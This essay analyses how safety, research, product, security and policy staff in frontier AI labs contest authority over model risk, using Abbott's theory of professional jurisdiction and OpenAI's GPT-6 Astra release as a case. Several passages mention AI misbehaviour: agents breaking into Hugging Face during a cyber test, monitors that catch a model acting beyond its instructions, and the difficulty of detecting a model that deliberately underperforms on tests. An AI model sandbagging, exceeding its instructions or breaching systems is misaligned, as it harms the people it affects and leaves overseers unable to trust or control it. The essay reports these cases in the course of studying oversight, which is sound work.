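# How safety, research, product and policy staff contest authority over risk inside AI labs

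## The staff groups in a frontier AI lab and the decisions they share

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Several groups of staff in each lab work on the harm its models could cause, and they differ in their professional training, what they measure and whom they answer to. When a model shows a worrying new ability, more than one group can plausibly claim that the problem is theirs to handle. The sociologist Andrew Abbott used the term "jurisdiction" for a group's recognized right to define a kind of problem and do the work of solving it. In the labs, jurisdiction over risk is unsettled, and staff contest it through ordinary decisions about training runs, tests and release dates.

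### The groups

Capability researchers design the training runs that produce the models, choose data and methods, and judge the results by scores on tests of reasoning, coding and similar skills. Their work serves the product staff who will sell the model and the executives whose plans depend on it. Alignment teams study how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. They measure how often a model deceives its user, gets around a restriction or exploits flaws in how it is graded. Their work serves everyone who has to rely on the model, starting with the lab. Many of their proposals would change training, so they need the capability researchers' cooperation.

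A preparedness team tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. The team reports to the executives who decide on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes its rules for testing dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. It covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or costs the economy at least several hundred billion dollars.

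Most harm falls far below that bar, and other teams deal with it. Responsible-AI teams review systems for fairness, privacy and social harm, for instance by comparing error rates across groups of people. They act for the people a product affects, many of whom never bought it. Trust-and-safety teams detect and respond to abuse of a product and harm to its users. They count violations and decide which accounts to restrict and when to send a case to a human reviewer. According to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), platform policy and legal staff in many technology firms write the rules that trust-and-safety staff enforce.

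Information security protects the company's computers, its customers' data and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It tracks access rights, weaknesses and intrusions. It has traditionally guarded against outsiders and dishonest employees, and since 2026 it has also had to guard against the lab's own models. Product managers serve customers. They decide which user problem to work on next and in what order to build features, and they track usage and sales. Lawyers represent the company and assess its exposure to lawsuits and regulators. The policy team deals with governments and public positions, and follows bills and official inquiries. Its work has little to do with "model policy", the rules for what a model may say or do, which different people often write.

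Yoo and colleagues' preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, covers technology firms in general, so its account needs adjusting for frontier labs. In an ordinary software company, the product manager starts from a user's problem and asks engineers for a solution. In a lab, researchers often produce a new ability first and product staff then look for a use for it, which gives research more influence.

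### One model from training to monitoring

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, and published enough about it for an outsider to follow its path from research to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for their work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. OpenAI seldom names the department behind each step, so an outsider must partly infer which groups had a stake in a decision from what each group does.

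In training, a model first learns to predict text from a very large body of data, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Capability researchers run training, but in the summer of 2026 they lost sole control of its timetable. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might be a very capable attacker. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on August 28. Security staff now had a say in the run because it had to meet their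 isolation standards, and alignment staff had one because OpenAI wanted stronger evidence of good behavior before continuing. OpenAI also had to choose which groups' paused work would resume first, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new, hardened environments before other work.

The same post sets an unusually explicit rule for a shared decision. Automated monitors watch the model during training and page the safety, security and research teams together when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Unless those teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company does not specify whose judgment prevails if a researcher calls the alarm false and a security engineer disagrees, though the default favors stopping. Monitoring also takes computing power that research teams could have used themselves.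 OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls blocking alignment evaluations, followed by a period of restricted use. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) Alignment staff have a stake at this point because they want to know whether the model respects limits, as do researchers and engineers, who want the best available tool for their work. One alignment test in the card replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra in place of the models that had originally done them. Astra drew about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

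Testing for dangerous capabilities leaves room for argument, even though it looks like the most technical step. To find out whether Astra could give a novice real help with biological weapons, OpenAI ran four evaluations, each with a threshold based on how experts perform. Astra scored 63 percent on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80, but it had declined to answer many of them. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses may be capable of more than its answers show, and this adjustment raised the score to 90 percent. Astra was then above the threshold on three of the four evaluations, and OpenAI classed it as High, the lower of its two levels of concern. The scoring rule made the result more cautious; without the adjustment, Astra would have stayed below the threshold on that test. Testers choose the rule, and they rank some way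 below anyone who signs off on a release.

The cybersecurity finding was harder to dispute. Without expert hints, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that the test version lacked some of the official version's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack. On September 1 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical, its highest level, but that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

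How to release Astra was a separate decision, and more staff groups had a stake in it. Product staff have reason to want few interruptions, and OpenAI warned customers that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. Security and trust-and-safety staff have reason to want narrow access. OpenAI opened the advanced cyber functions only to vetted defenders, through a program named Daybreak Blue. With that access, Astra completed 92 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 2.4 percent without it, according to the system card. Whoever vets the applicants therefore controls much of the risk. The company also restricts access in what it considers high-risk jurisdictions, a decision in which lawyers and the policy team can expect a say.

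After release, two monitoring systems run on the same conversations. One, which is trust-and-safety work, checks for users misusing the model and can lead to a restricted or banned account. The other addresses an alignment question by checking whether the model is acting beyond its instructions, and it can pause a customer's task midway. Promises to customers limit both kinds of work. Because OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data, it cannot always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation. Alignment staff, product managers and lawyers could each reasonably claim the final say on how to balance these promises against the need to explain such decisions.

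### Doing, advising and deciding

A group can do most of the work on a risk and have no power over the outcome. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company said in August 2026 it would revise, formally separates testing, advice and decisions. Staff run the tests and compile the reports, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads them and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI described the same sequence for Astra, with an internal report on safeguards informing the group's recommendation and then leadership's decision.

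In practice, the division between advising and deciding is less clear. The advisers make some decisions themselves. They approve the descriptions of how each severe harm could occur and rule on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. They are also instructed to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so their advice already takes the product side's interest into account. For the newer reviews between stages, OpenAI wrote in November only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisers. This could be loose wording, or it could mean that the advisory step is optional for some decisions.

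The power to stop a model and the power to release it also belong to different people. The staff who answer a top-priority alert can halt a training run, and a team that sets the pass mark of a blocking test can keep a model away from employees, but neither can approve a launch. OpenAI has been extending the power to stop. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It presents this as an early guideline and an aspiration, so it is not yet clear who could refuse to let a run continue.

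Many groups have neither power. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in American technology companies and found that they had little authority over products. One described a team with its own managers, engineers and designers that had to find products to work on: "We had no actual responsibility for any product." Such staff do risk work, and sometimes advise, when invited by the people they are meant to influence. Informal influence also matters, and a safeguard can disappear without anyone formally deciding against it. Yoo and colleagues point out that product managers themselves lead mostly through influence, and that features engineers judge too costly often drop out of the plan without a formal decision.

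Before assessing a risk, a lab must also decide which of its processes should handle it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, the danger that a model might manipulate people's opinions on a large scale, from its Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. The company chose to address it through its rules for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning with its tools, and its investigations of misuse. Work on persuasion continued, but the framework no longer required a capability report on it for the advisory group before a launch.

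### How outsiders know

Almost everything public about these disputes comes from someone with a stake in them. The companies' own frameworks and system cards are the fullest source, and they include some unflattering details. In the Astra card, OpenAI conceded that if the model deliberately underperformed on tests, the company would probably fail to catch it reliably. But these documents give the official procedure and the outcome, and are written as "we". When OpenAI reports that it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a reader cannot tell who argued for the delay or who lost. Some of these documents are also written for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. It covers "harmful manipulation", which is closely related to the persuasion risk that the company had dropped from its other framework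 a year earlier. A risk may be listed because a law mentions it, so its presence is weak evidence about who inside the company works on it.

Press reports and leaked memos can identify the people and groups behind a company's "we", but they depend on whoever chose to talk. A memo preserves what someone wrote at the time, but it usually gives one side's case on one day, and executives who expect leaks write with outside readers in mind. Reporters and companies also sometimes disagree on the basic facts. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and maintained that the team remained. Both could be describing the same reorganization, since a team can keep its name and lose its people or its tasks.

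Departing staff are the best-informed sources, but their accounts are the hardest to assess. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who then published an open letter asking the company to protect open discussion of safety concerns and the ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers have reputations to defend, and OpenAI has an interest in keeping its remaining staff calm. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the internal investigation. Public accounts are also a skewed sample, because contented leavers rarely write open letters and some discontented ones could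 not. Until the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in Vox in May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers put leavers' vested shares at risk if they would not promise to refrain from criticism.

Interview studies are better evidence of a pattern than any single letter because participants are anonymous and answer similar questions. Their weakness is sampling. Ahlawat and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn, personal networks and referrals between February and July 2023, at five enterprise software companies and three social media companies. They did not seek out legal or policy teams, and they excluded researchers with no link to products. The ten product and project managers in the sample worked on ethics themselves, so the study covers only the ethics side of negotiations with product teams. Its finding of weak authority probably applies to responsible-AI staff in frontier labs,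 but it is a poor guide to alignment researchers, who often work much closer to the training run.

Court filings are useful because they contain sworn testimony and unedited old emails. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made many of the founders' early messages public. But lawyers pick exhibits to win a case, and that case was far more about the company's nonprofit origins and who controls it than about any review of a model.

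Outside assessors who work within the company are a newer source of evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger who writes as thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organizations on November 16, 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training records and researchers. OpenAI may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo should be able to report technical findings fairly freely under these terms, but an account of who overruled whom would come mostly from conversations and so would need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof.

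## Abbott's theory of professional jurisdiction

The idea that occupations compete for jurisdiction comes from the history of doctors, lawyers, clergy and librarians. Earlier sociologists had mostly studied how a profession organizes itself, such as when it founded its first school, national association or licensing system. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott started from the work instead, asking which problems a group claims as its own, which other groups want them, and what happens to neighboring groups when a claim succeeds. Most of his cases were occupations whose members were spread over many workplaces, so the theory needs testing before anyone applies it to the staff of a single company.

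### Professions as a system

Abbott loosely defined a profession as an exclusive occupational group that applies fairly abstract knowledge to particular cases. By abstract knowledge he meant the general, teachable ideas from which a group derives its practical techniques. The definition does not require a licence. He said car mechanics would qualify if they had a general theory of engines and used it to claim all engine repair. Many occupations defend their work, but Abbott reserved the word "profession" for those that can use abstract knowledge to take over problems they have not handled before.

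Jurisdiction is more or less exclusive, so professions form a system in which one group's gain affects the others. A group that loses work looks for new work, often at a third group's expense. An expanding group may neglect its old tasks, which another group then takes over.

*Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006) used this theory to explain a long dispute over whether American lawyers could form partnerships with accountants and other professionals. In the 1980s accountants began a worldwide push to lead professional services for business, and offered consulting in areas as far from bookkeeping as systems engineering and litigation support. They made the most progress in countries such as France and Spain, where the legal profession was traditionally fragmented and therefore weaker. Other writers had blamed scheming or friendly legislators. Nnona thought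 these explanations might be partly true but left out the history of both professions and the pressure on each from other neighboring professions.

For *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), an article that summarized part of his coming book, Abbott collected lawyers' complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England and two American states. The lawyers' main competitors were corporations in America and the state in England. But complaints show only the losses that somebody fought. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the English solicitors' body, observed that the merchants of the City of London had practically stopped taking their disputes to the High Court and were using private arbitrators instead. Abbott found little evidence that lawyers had attacked the arbitrators. A risk team in an AI lab could lose work in the same way if product managers stopped bringing it their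 questions.

### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divided expert work into diagnosis, treatment and inference. In diagnosis, the professional assembles the facts of a case and places it in a category the profession recognizes. Treatment is the action the profession takes on cases in that category. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the right treatment is not obvious from the diagnosis. A doctor needs little inference to treat a broken wrist but a great deal to treat a patient with six vague symptoms.

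Diagnosis matters most in a contest because how a problem is classified often determines who is in charge of it. Heavy drinking is a matter for the clergy if it is a sin, for the courts if it is an offense, and for doctors if it is a disease. Abbott also distinguished a task's objective qualities, which come from technology or the way organizations work, from its subjective qualities, which come from how a profession has defined it. *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, which applies the theory to health care, treats the subjective qualities as much more open to dispute. A rival profession can offer a different account of why people drink, though it cannot change what alcohol does to the liver. Abbott called this strategy abstraction, which *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of Dutch neurosurgery between 1930 and 1952, describes as redefining an existing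 problem so that it falls within one's own domain.

The amount of inference that work requires affects how well a group can hold on to it. If the work requires too little, people with less training can do it from written instructions. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book of the same name, recounts how librarians codified cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, and how it then passed to clerical workers lower in the occupation. Work that requires too much inference is also hard to hold. If every case calls for fresh judgment and nobody can tell whether the treatment succeeded, outsiders have little reason to trust one group's judgment over another's. A group's position is strongest when its work is too difficult to reduce to a checklist but regular enough for the group to show results.

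### Where groups make their claims

A group has to persuade someone that a problem belongs to it, and Abbott distinguished three arenas in which it can try: the law, public opinion and the workplace. The legal arena includes legislatures, courts and licensing bodies, which act slowly but can give a group a monopoly and punish intruders. The law also limits which claims are worth making. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, a study of whether nurses should prescribe medicines, points out that doctors and nurses adjust their arguments to fit the legislative framework that the government creates.

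In the arena of public opinion, a group tries to become the one people think of first when they have a certain kind of problem. The accountants' campaign shows how the formal and public arenas can interact. In July 2000 a commission of the American Bar Association recommended changing the professional rule that barred lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers, but the association's delegates rejected the proposal. State bar authorities kept debating the question. By Nnona's account, their activity tapered off after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002, which badly damaged accountants' credibility.

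People at work settle who does what from day to day, and the result may differ from what the law or a formal agreement prescribes. Between 1937 and 1944, American lawyers' organizations signed national agreements with collection agencies, insurance adjusters, trust companies, real estate agents and accountants about which work belonged to whom. Abbott gave these agreements little attention in his 1986 article because his sources indicated that practitioners ignored the state-level versions and that the national ones had little to do with what happened at work. This is a further reason for caution about the frameworks that AI labs publish, which may also differ from what their staff do in practice.

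### The types of settlement

Contests usually end in a settlement, which lasts until something disturbs it. Abbott described six kinds of settlement, including full jurisdiction, in which one group controls the problem and its rivals leave. His book describes how Americans once took everyday personal problems, such as grief, anxiety and unhappy marriages, to the clergy. By the middle of the twentieth century, psychotherapists had taken over so completely that ministers were learning psychotherapy. But the psychotherapists' control was full only in relation to the clergy, because psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers went on competing with one another.

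Under subordination, one group keeps control and delegates some of the work to another, as doctors did with nurses. Subordinates let the controlling group handle a large volume of work, but they also learn how to do it themselves. English solicitors depended heavily on managing clerks, who by one estimate outnumbered them five to one in 1939. When the state began taking over legal work in the 1890s, at least some of the clerks took state jobs.

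A division of labor splits a problem between groups of roughly equal standing. Accountants and lawyers divided tax work this way, after what Abbott called a "long and violent history of court cases and confrontation". Under an intellectual settlement, one group controls the knowledge in a field but lets others practice. These settlements tend to be unstable, because people who practice every day soon start producing knowledge of their own. American psychotherapy came close to an intellectual settlement after the Second World War, when psychiatry still supplied much of the theory. *Contested jurisdictions* describes how psychologists who had treated combat troops wanted to continue in peacetime, when more than 50,000 veterans were in Veterans' Administration hospitals and federal money was available.

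An advisory settlement gives one group the right to interpret or comment on work that another controls. The clergy had this role in medicine and psychiatry. Abbott thought an advisory role could be the start of a takeover or what remained after a defeat, so whether the role is growing or shrinking matters more than whether it exists. The last type of settlement divides work on a problem by client. In England, physicians once treated the upper class, surgeons the middle class and apothecaries the poor, often for the same complaints.

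Abbott presented settlements mainly as the outcomes of contests and gave less attention to which settlements a profession would choose. Sako, Qian and Attolini (2022), in *Future of professional work*, studied this choice using online job advertisements from Britain and the United States for 2014 to 2020. They distinguished protective professions, which shield their work from outsiders, from cooperative ones, which rely on other experts. They expected protective lawyers to do new digital tasks themselves or hand them to paralegals, and cooperative lawyers to rely on equals such as data scientists. They tested this by comparing traditional law firms with firms licensed under looser ownership rules, the United States with Britain, and the legal sector with other sectors. The results supported their hypothesis, and employers paid a smaller premium for digital skills where lawyers were more protective.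 Job advertisements show what employers wanted, but the new recruits may have ended up doing different work.

### New technology and learning on the job

New technology is one of the main causes of disturbance to a settlement. It can open an area of work that nobody controls yet, or close one by making a skill unnecessary. It can also make difficult work routine, so that the work moves to cheaper staff. Microfilm and later computers threatened librarians' work, while the spread of school libraries gave them a new area. X-ray machines needed technicians to operate them, and radiologists later protested when those technicians began to interpret the images.

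A technology can also produce a new occupation. Sako and colleagues discuss the example of data science, citing fieldwork by Brandt, who found that data scientists never started jurisdictional conflicts. Their profession was still forming, and much of their work was building infrastructure for other people's decisions. Brandt expected conflict to become more likely as their systems moved from storing data toward acting on it. The staff who test AI models have followed a similar path, since results that once went into research papers can now delay a product.

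Boundaries also shift without new technology, because people who work side by side learn each other's jobs, a process Abbott called workplace assimilation. Members of a neighboring group pick up a practical, or "craft", version of a profession's knowledge, which lacks the theory but is often good enough for most cases. Few researchers studied this process in detail before Johannessen (2018), in *Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction*, observed nurses in a Norwegian emergency clinic. The nurses learned by doing work similar to the physicians', discussing cases with colleagues, using medical reference works to guide their decisions, and comparing their own assessments with what the physicians later wrote in the patient record.

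Staff in AI labs have similar opportunities to learn each other's work, since different teams may read the same test results and incident reports, and many of their members have similar technical training. A trust-and-safety analyst who sees how security engineers rate a hundred suspicious requests will probably be able to rate the next one alone. The previous year's organization chart may then list the engineers as responsible for ratings they no longer make.

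### An invented example: a model that helps find software flaws

The following case is invented. Three weeks before a lab plans to release a model, testers give it programs containing 40 known security flaws. The model finds 12 without help and 22 when an expert gives it hints. It can rarely turn a flaw into a working attack. Its ability to find flaws would help programmers check their own code, and it would also help criminals break into other people's systems.

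Each group can describe the finding accurately and still reach a different conclusion about what to do.

| Staff group | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | A dangerous capability that may have reached a threshold in the safety framework | Further tests with expert attackers, a formal risk level, and the safeguards that level requires |
| Security | A threat to the company's own systems and to software that others depend on | Check the company's code first, limit internal access, and warn the makers of affected software |
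| Trust and safety | A likely source of abuse by a small number of customers | Usage rules, automated detection, and account restrictions |
| Product | A valuable feature for programmers, with some risk of misuse | Sell it as a code-checking tool, with extra verification for advanced use |
| Policy | A possible conflict with what the company has told governments and the public | Review earlier commitments, brief the relevant agencies, and prepare a public explanation |

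The groups also rely on different evidence. Preparedness staff would ask how many of the 40 flaws an ordinary attacker could find with free tools. If the answer is ten, the model adds little. Security engineers might reply that an attacker needs only one flaw. Trust-and-safety staff would look at what customers had tried to do with earlier models, while product managers would look at how many customers had asked for help checking code. Policy staff would consider how a regulator would read the results after a serious attack. More testing could answer the preparedness team's question without changing the other groups' views of what kind of problem this is.

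Under full jurisdiction, the preparedness team would set the risk level, the safeguards and the earliest release date, and the other teams would carry out its decisions. Under subordination, trust-and-safety staff would run the monitoring, but the preparedness team would decide what counts as a suspicious request. A division of labor could put security in charge of everything before release and trust-and-safety staff in charge of everything after it. The two teams would then dispute the handover, for example who deals with a flaw that the model found in testing and that a customer exploits a month later.

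In an intellectual settlement, the preparedness team would write the tests and define "meaningful help to an attacker", and each product team would apply the definition to its own release. In an advisory settlement, the preparedness team could recommend a delay and executives could refuse it, similar to OpenAI's arrangement, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides. The lab could also divide the work by client. Security engineers would vet the companies and government agencies that want advanced access, and the trust and safety team would handle ordinary subscribers. It would then be unclear which team should handle a subscriber who works for a hospital and needs the advanced version.

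The amount of inference a decision requires would influence which settlement lasts. If the lab adopted a rule restricting access to any model that finds more than 20 flaws with hints, the test would be easy to automate. The preparedness team would then lose part of its claim to special judgment, though it might gain influence if it chose the number 20. If the lab instead asked whether the world would be safer with the model released, no team could demonstrate that its answer was right, and executives would have good reason to decide for themselves. The preparedness team has its best claim to questions between these extremes, perhaps how closely the expert's hints resemble the help a real attacker could get.

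A gain for one group would also change the others' work. If security took over customer vetting, trust and safety might lose the cases that gave it contact with executives and be left with routine account bans. It might then look for new work, for instance by claiming that it is a form of product abuse when a model acts beyond its instructions, and alignment researchers would probably object.

### How well the theory fits lab staff

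One objection to applying Abbott's theory to AI labs is that most of these staff do not belong to a profession in the classical sense. An alignment researcher needs no licence, and no professional body can stop a product manager from designing a safety test. Company lawyers and trust-and-safety workers are partial exceptions. Lawyers belong to a bar with its own duties and sanctions, and trust-and-safety workers have had the Trust & Safety Professional Association since 2020, although it cannot decide who may do the work. Unlike a doctor, who keeps their professional standing after leaving a hospital, a researcher who leaves a lab keeps the skill but loses access to the unreleased model, and with it most of any claim to judge that model's risks.

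The employer therefore has a far larger role than in Abbott's main examples, because it pays for the work, uses the results and decides between the claimants. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Professions and organizations*, observed that earlier theory, including Abbott's, had concentrated on how professions pursue their own interests in society at large. They described a growing interest in how professions develop within organizations and how organizations shape professional identity and regulation. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* draws a related point from the sociologist Eliot Freidson, that a profession's autonomy depends on institutional arrangements, not technical skill alone. By that reasoning, even the best testers in a lab have no independence unless the company grants it or a law requires it.

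Research inside companies shows that occupational groups compete for jurisdiction even when they share an employer. Beth Bechky's *Object Lessons* (2003) examines engineers, technicians and assemblers at a company that made equipment for producing semiconductors. The engineers designed the machines and drew the plans for them, the technicians built prototypes, and the assemblers built the finished products. Each group's claim to the work rested partly on physical objects. The drawings gave the engineers authority because they were the official statement of how to build a machine. Technicians and assemblers knew from handling the machines where a drawing was unclear or wrong, which gave them a basis for challenging the engineers. The groups used drawings and machines to solve problems together, but also to defend or extend their own areas of work.

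Three parts of Abbott's theory apply in Bechky's setting without depending on a licensing law: groups claim tasks by claiming to understand them best, they compete for tasks within the workplace itself, and formal authority can differ from practical knowledge. In an AI lab, the nearest equivalents of Bechky's engineering drawings are probably test specifications, risk thresholds and system cards. OpenAI's rule of counting Astra's refusals as correct answers worked like such a drawing, because whoever may change a rule of this kind has a say in the risk level. The comparison is limited because Bechky's three groups differed clearly in status and training, whereas a capability researcher and an alignment researcher may have studied in the same department and can exchange jobs.

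Status still matters within organizations. *Beyond Occupational Differences* (2014), DiBenigno and Kellogg's field study of an American hospital, summarizes earlier research, including Bechky's, which found that cooperation is difficult partly because occupational groups pass low-status "dirty work" to subordinates and protect their boundaries. Different beliefs and incompatible working routines also make cooperation harder. In a lab, reading thousands of abusive conversations is an obvious candidate for dirty work. If the theory holds, groups should try to hand it to someone else and compete for higher-status tasks such as designing a new test for deception, even though the conversations may contain better evidence of harm.

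Abbott's concepts of the legal arena and full jurisdiction fit AI labs least well. A statutory monopoly can last for generations, but a chief executive can give a team complete control of a risk and take it back within the same week. If Sako and colleagues' argument about lawyers extends to groups without legal protection, lab staff should depend more on divisions of labor and advisory roles than on monopolies, but nobody has tested this on AI companies. The theory's competitive language can also mislead, because colleagues who work to the same deadline and own shares in the same company have strong reasons to cooperate. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, quotes Abbott's description of professions as "carnivorous competitors", but it also looks at how groups build cooperative settlements.

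The 2019 review of Abbott's book concluded that, even for established professions, the theory can indicate where contests will break out but cannot predict who will win them, because it has too many variables and Abbott gave no formula for weighing them. The theory is harder to apply to AI labs because most of the groups there are new. Sako and colleagues suggest that when a profession is still emerging, its settlements are more like temporary stages on the way to legitimacy. A lab's current division of risk work may therefore reflect its last reorganization more than any lasting balance between the groups.

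## Whether AI safety has the expert knowledge a profession needs

A skeptic can use Abbott's theory to argue that AI safety staff have a weak claim to decide anything about risk. In that theory, a group keeps jurisdiction over a problem only if it has abstract (general and teachable) knowledge that rival groups lack. The skeptic adds that AI safety has no agreed theory, no reliable measures and no formal training of its own. If both premises are true, executives lose little by giving the work to capability researchers, security engineers or product teams.

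The premise that a group needs abstract knowledge to keep control of its work is plausible for professions that compete for the public's trust over decades. Inside a company, a group can also keep its work because an executive assigns it, a law requires it, or the group has practical knowledge that others lack. Bechky's assemblers, for example, knew where the engineers' drawings were wrong. Knowledge still matters to a safety team, because a team whose findings nobody else believes depends entirely on an executive's goodwill. But it is fairer to judge the team by whether other groups in the lab accept its diagnosis of a problem, even against their own interests, than by whether its knowledge is exclusive.

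### Shared training and disagreement about the risks

Safety and capability researchers learn largely the same things and use overlapping techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an influential version in 2017, and it later helped turn language models into usable chatbots. People also move between the two kinds of work. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, then led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-3, and now runs Anthropic. His career is little evidence of how common such moves are, but he needed no separate qualification for either kind of work.

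It is also unclear which work counts as AI safety. The simplest definition covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this definition conflicts with how the field's researchers and organizations talk. Under it, the work of responsible-AI and trust-and-safety staff would count as AI safety as much as alignment research does.

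Experts also disagree about the size of the risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57. Many respondents barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63 percent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Only about 10 percent of the people Field invited replied, and safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, made up 9 percent of the sample.

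These answers help the skeptic less than they seem to, because they suggest that safety researchers do have concepts their colleagues lack. But a concept most colleagues have never heard of cannot carry much authority with them. Doctors disagree mostly with other doctors, whereas the sharpest disagreement in Field's survey was between safety researchers and everyone else. A product manager could easily suspect that people who are already worried choose safety jobs and then find what they expected. The groups also agreed on something, with 77 percent of respondents saying that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

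### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything apart from a model's general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

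| Benchmark | A higher score means the model is better at | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG attacks | Resisting text designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 |
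| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A lab could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. This is a problem for a safety team's claim to jurisdiction, because the capability researchers would have produced the improvement.

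The study is dated, since it tested models of Llama 3's generation, and some of its results need care. QuALITY tests reading comprehension, and safety researchers used it in experiments on supervising stronger models, so its high correlation is weak evidence of whether they can measure safety. Results for calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, depended on the formula. With the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 0.20. Knowing which formula to use is the kind of abstract knowledge the skeptic asks for, though any good statistician has it.

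Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later found a different weakness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently, perhaps because their designers understood the concept differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as tests of a single concept should. Capability researchers therefore also lack measures that clearly separate one concept from another, but their tests tend to put the same models on top, which helps them convince executives.

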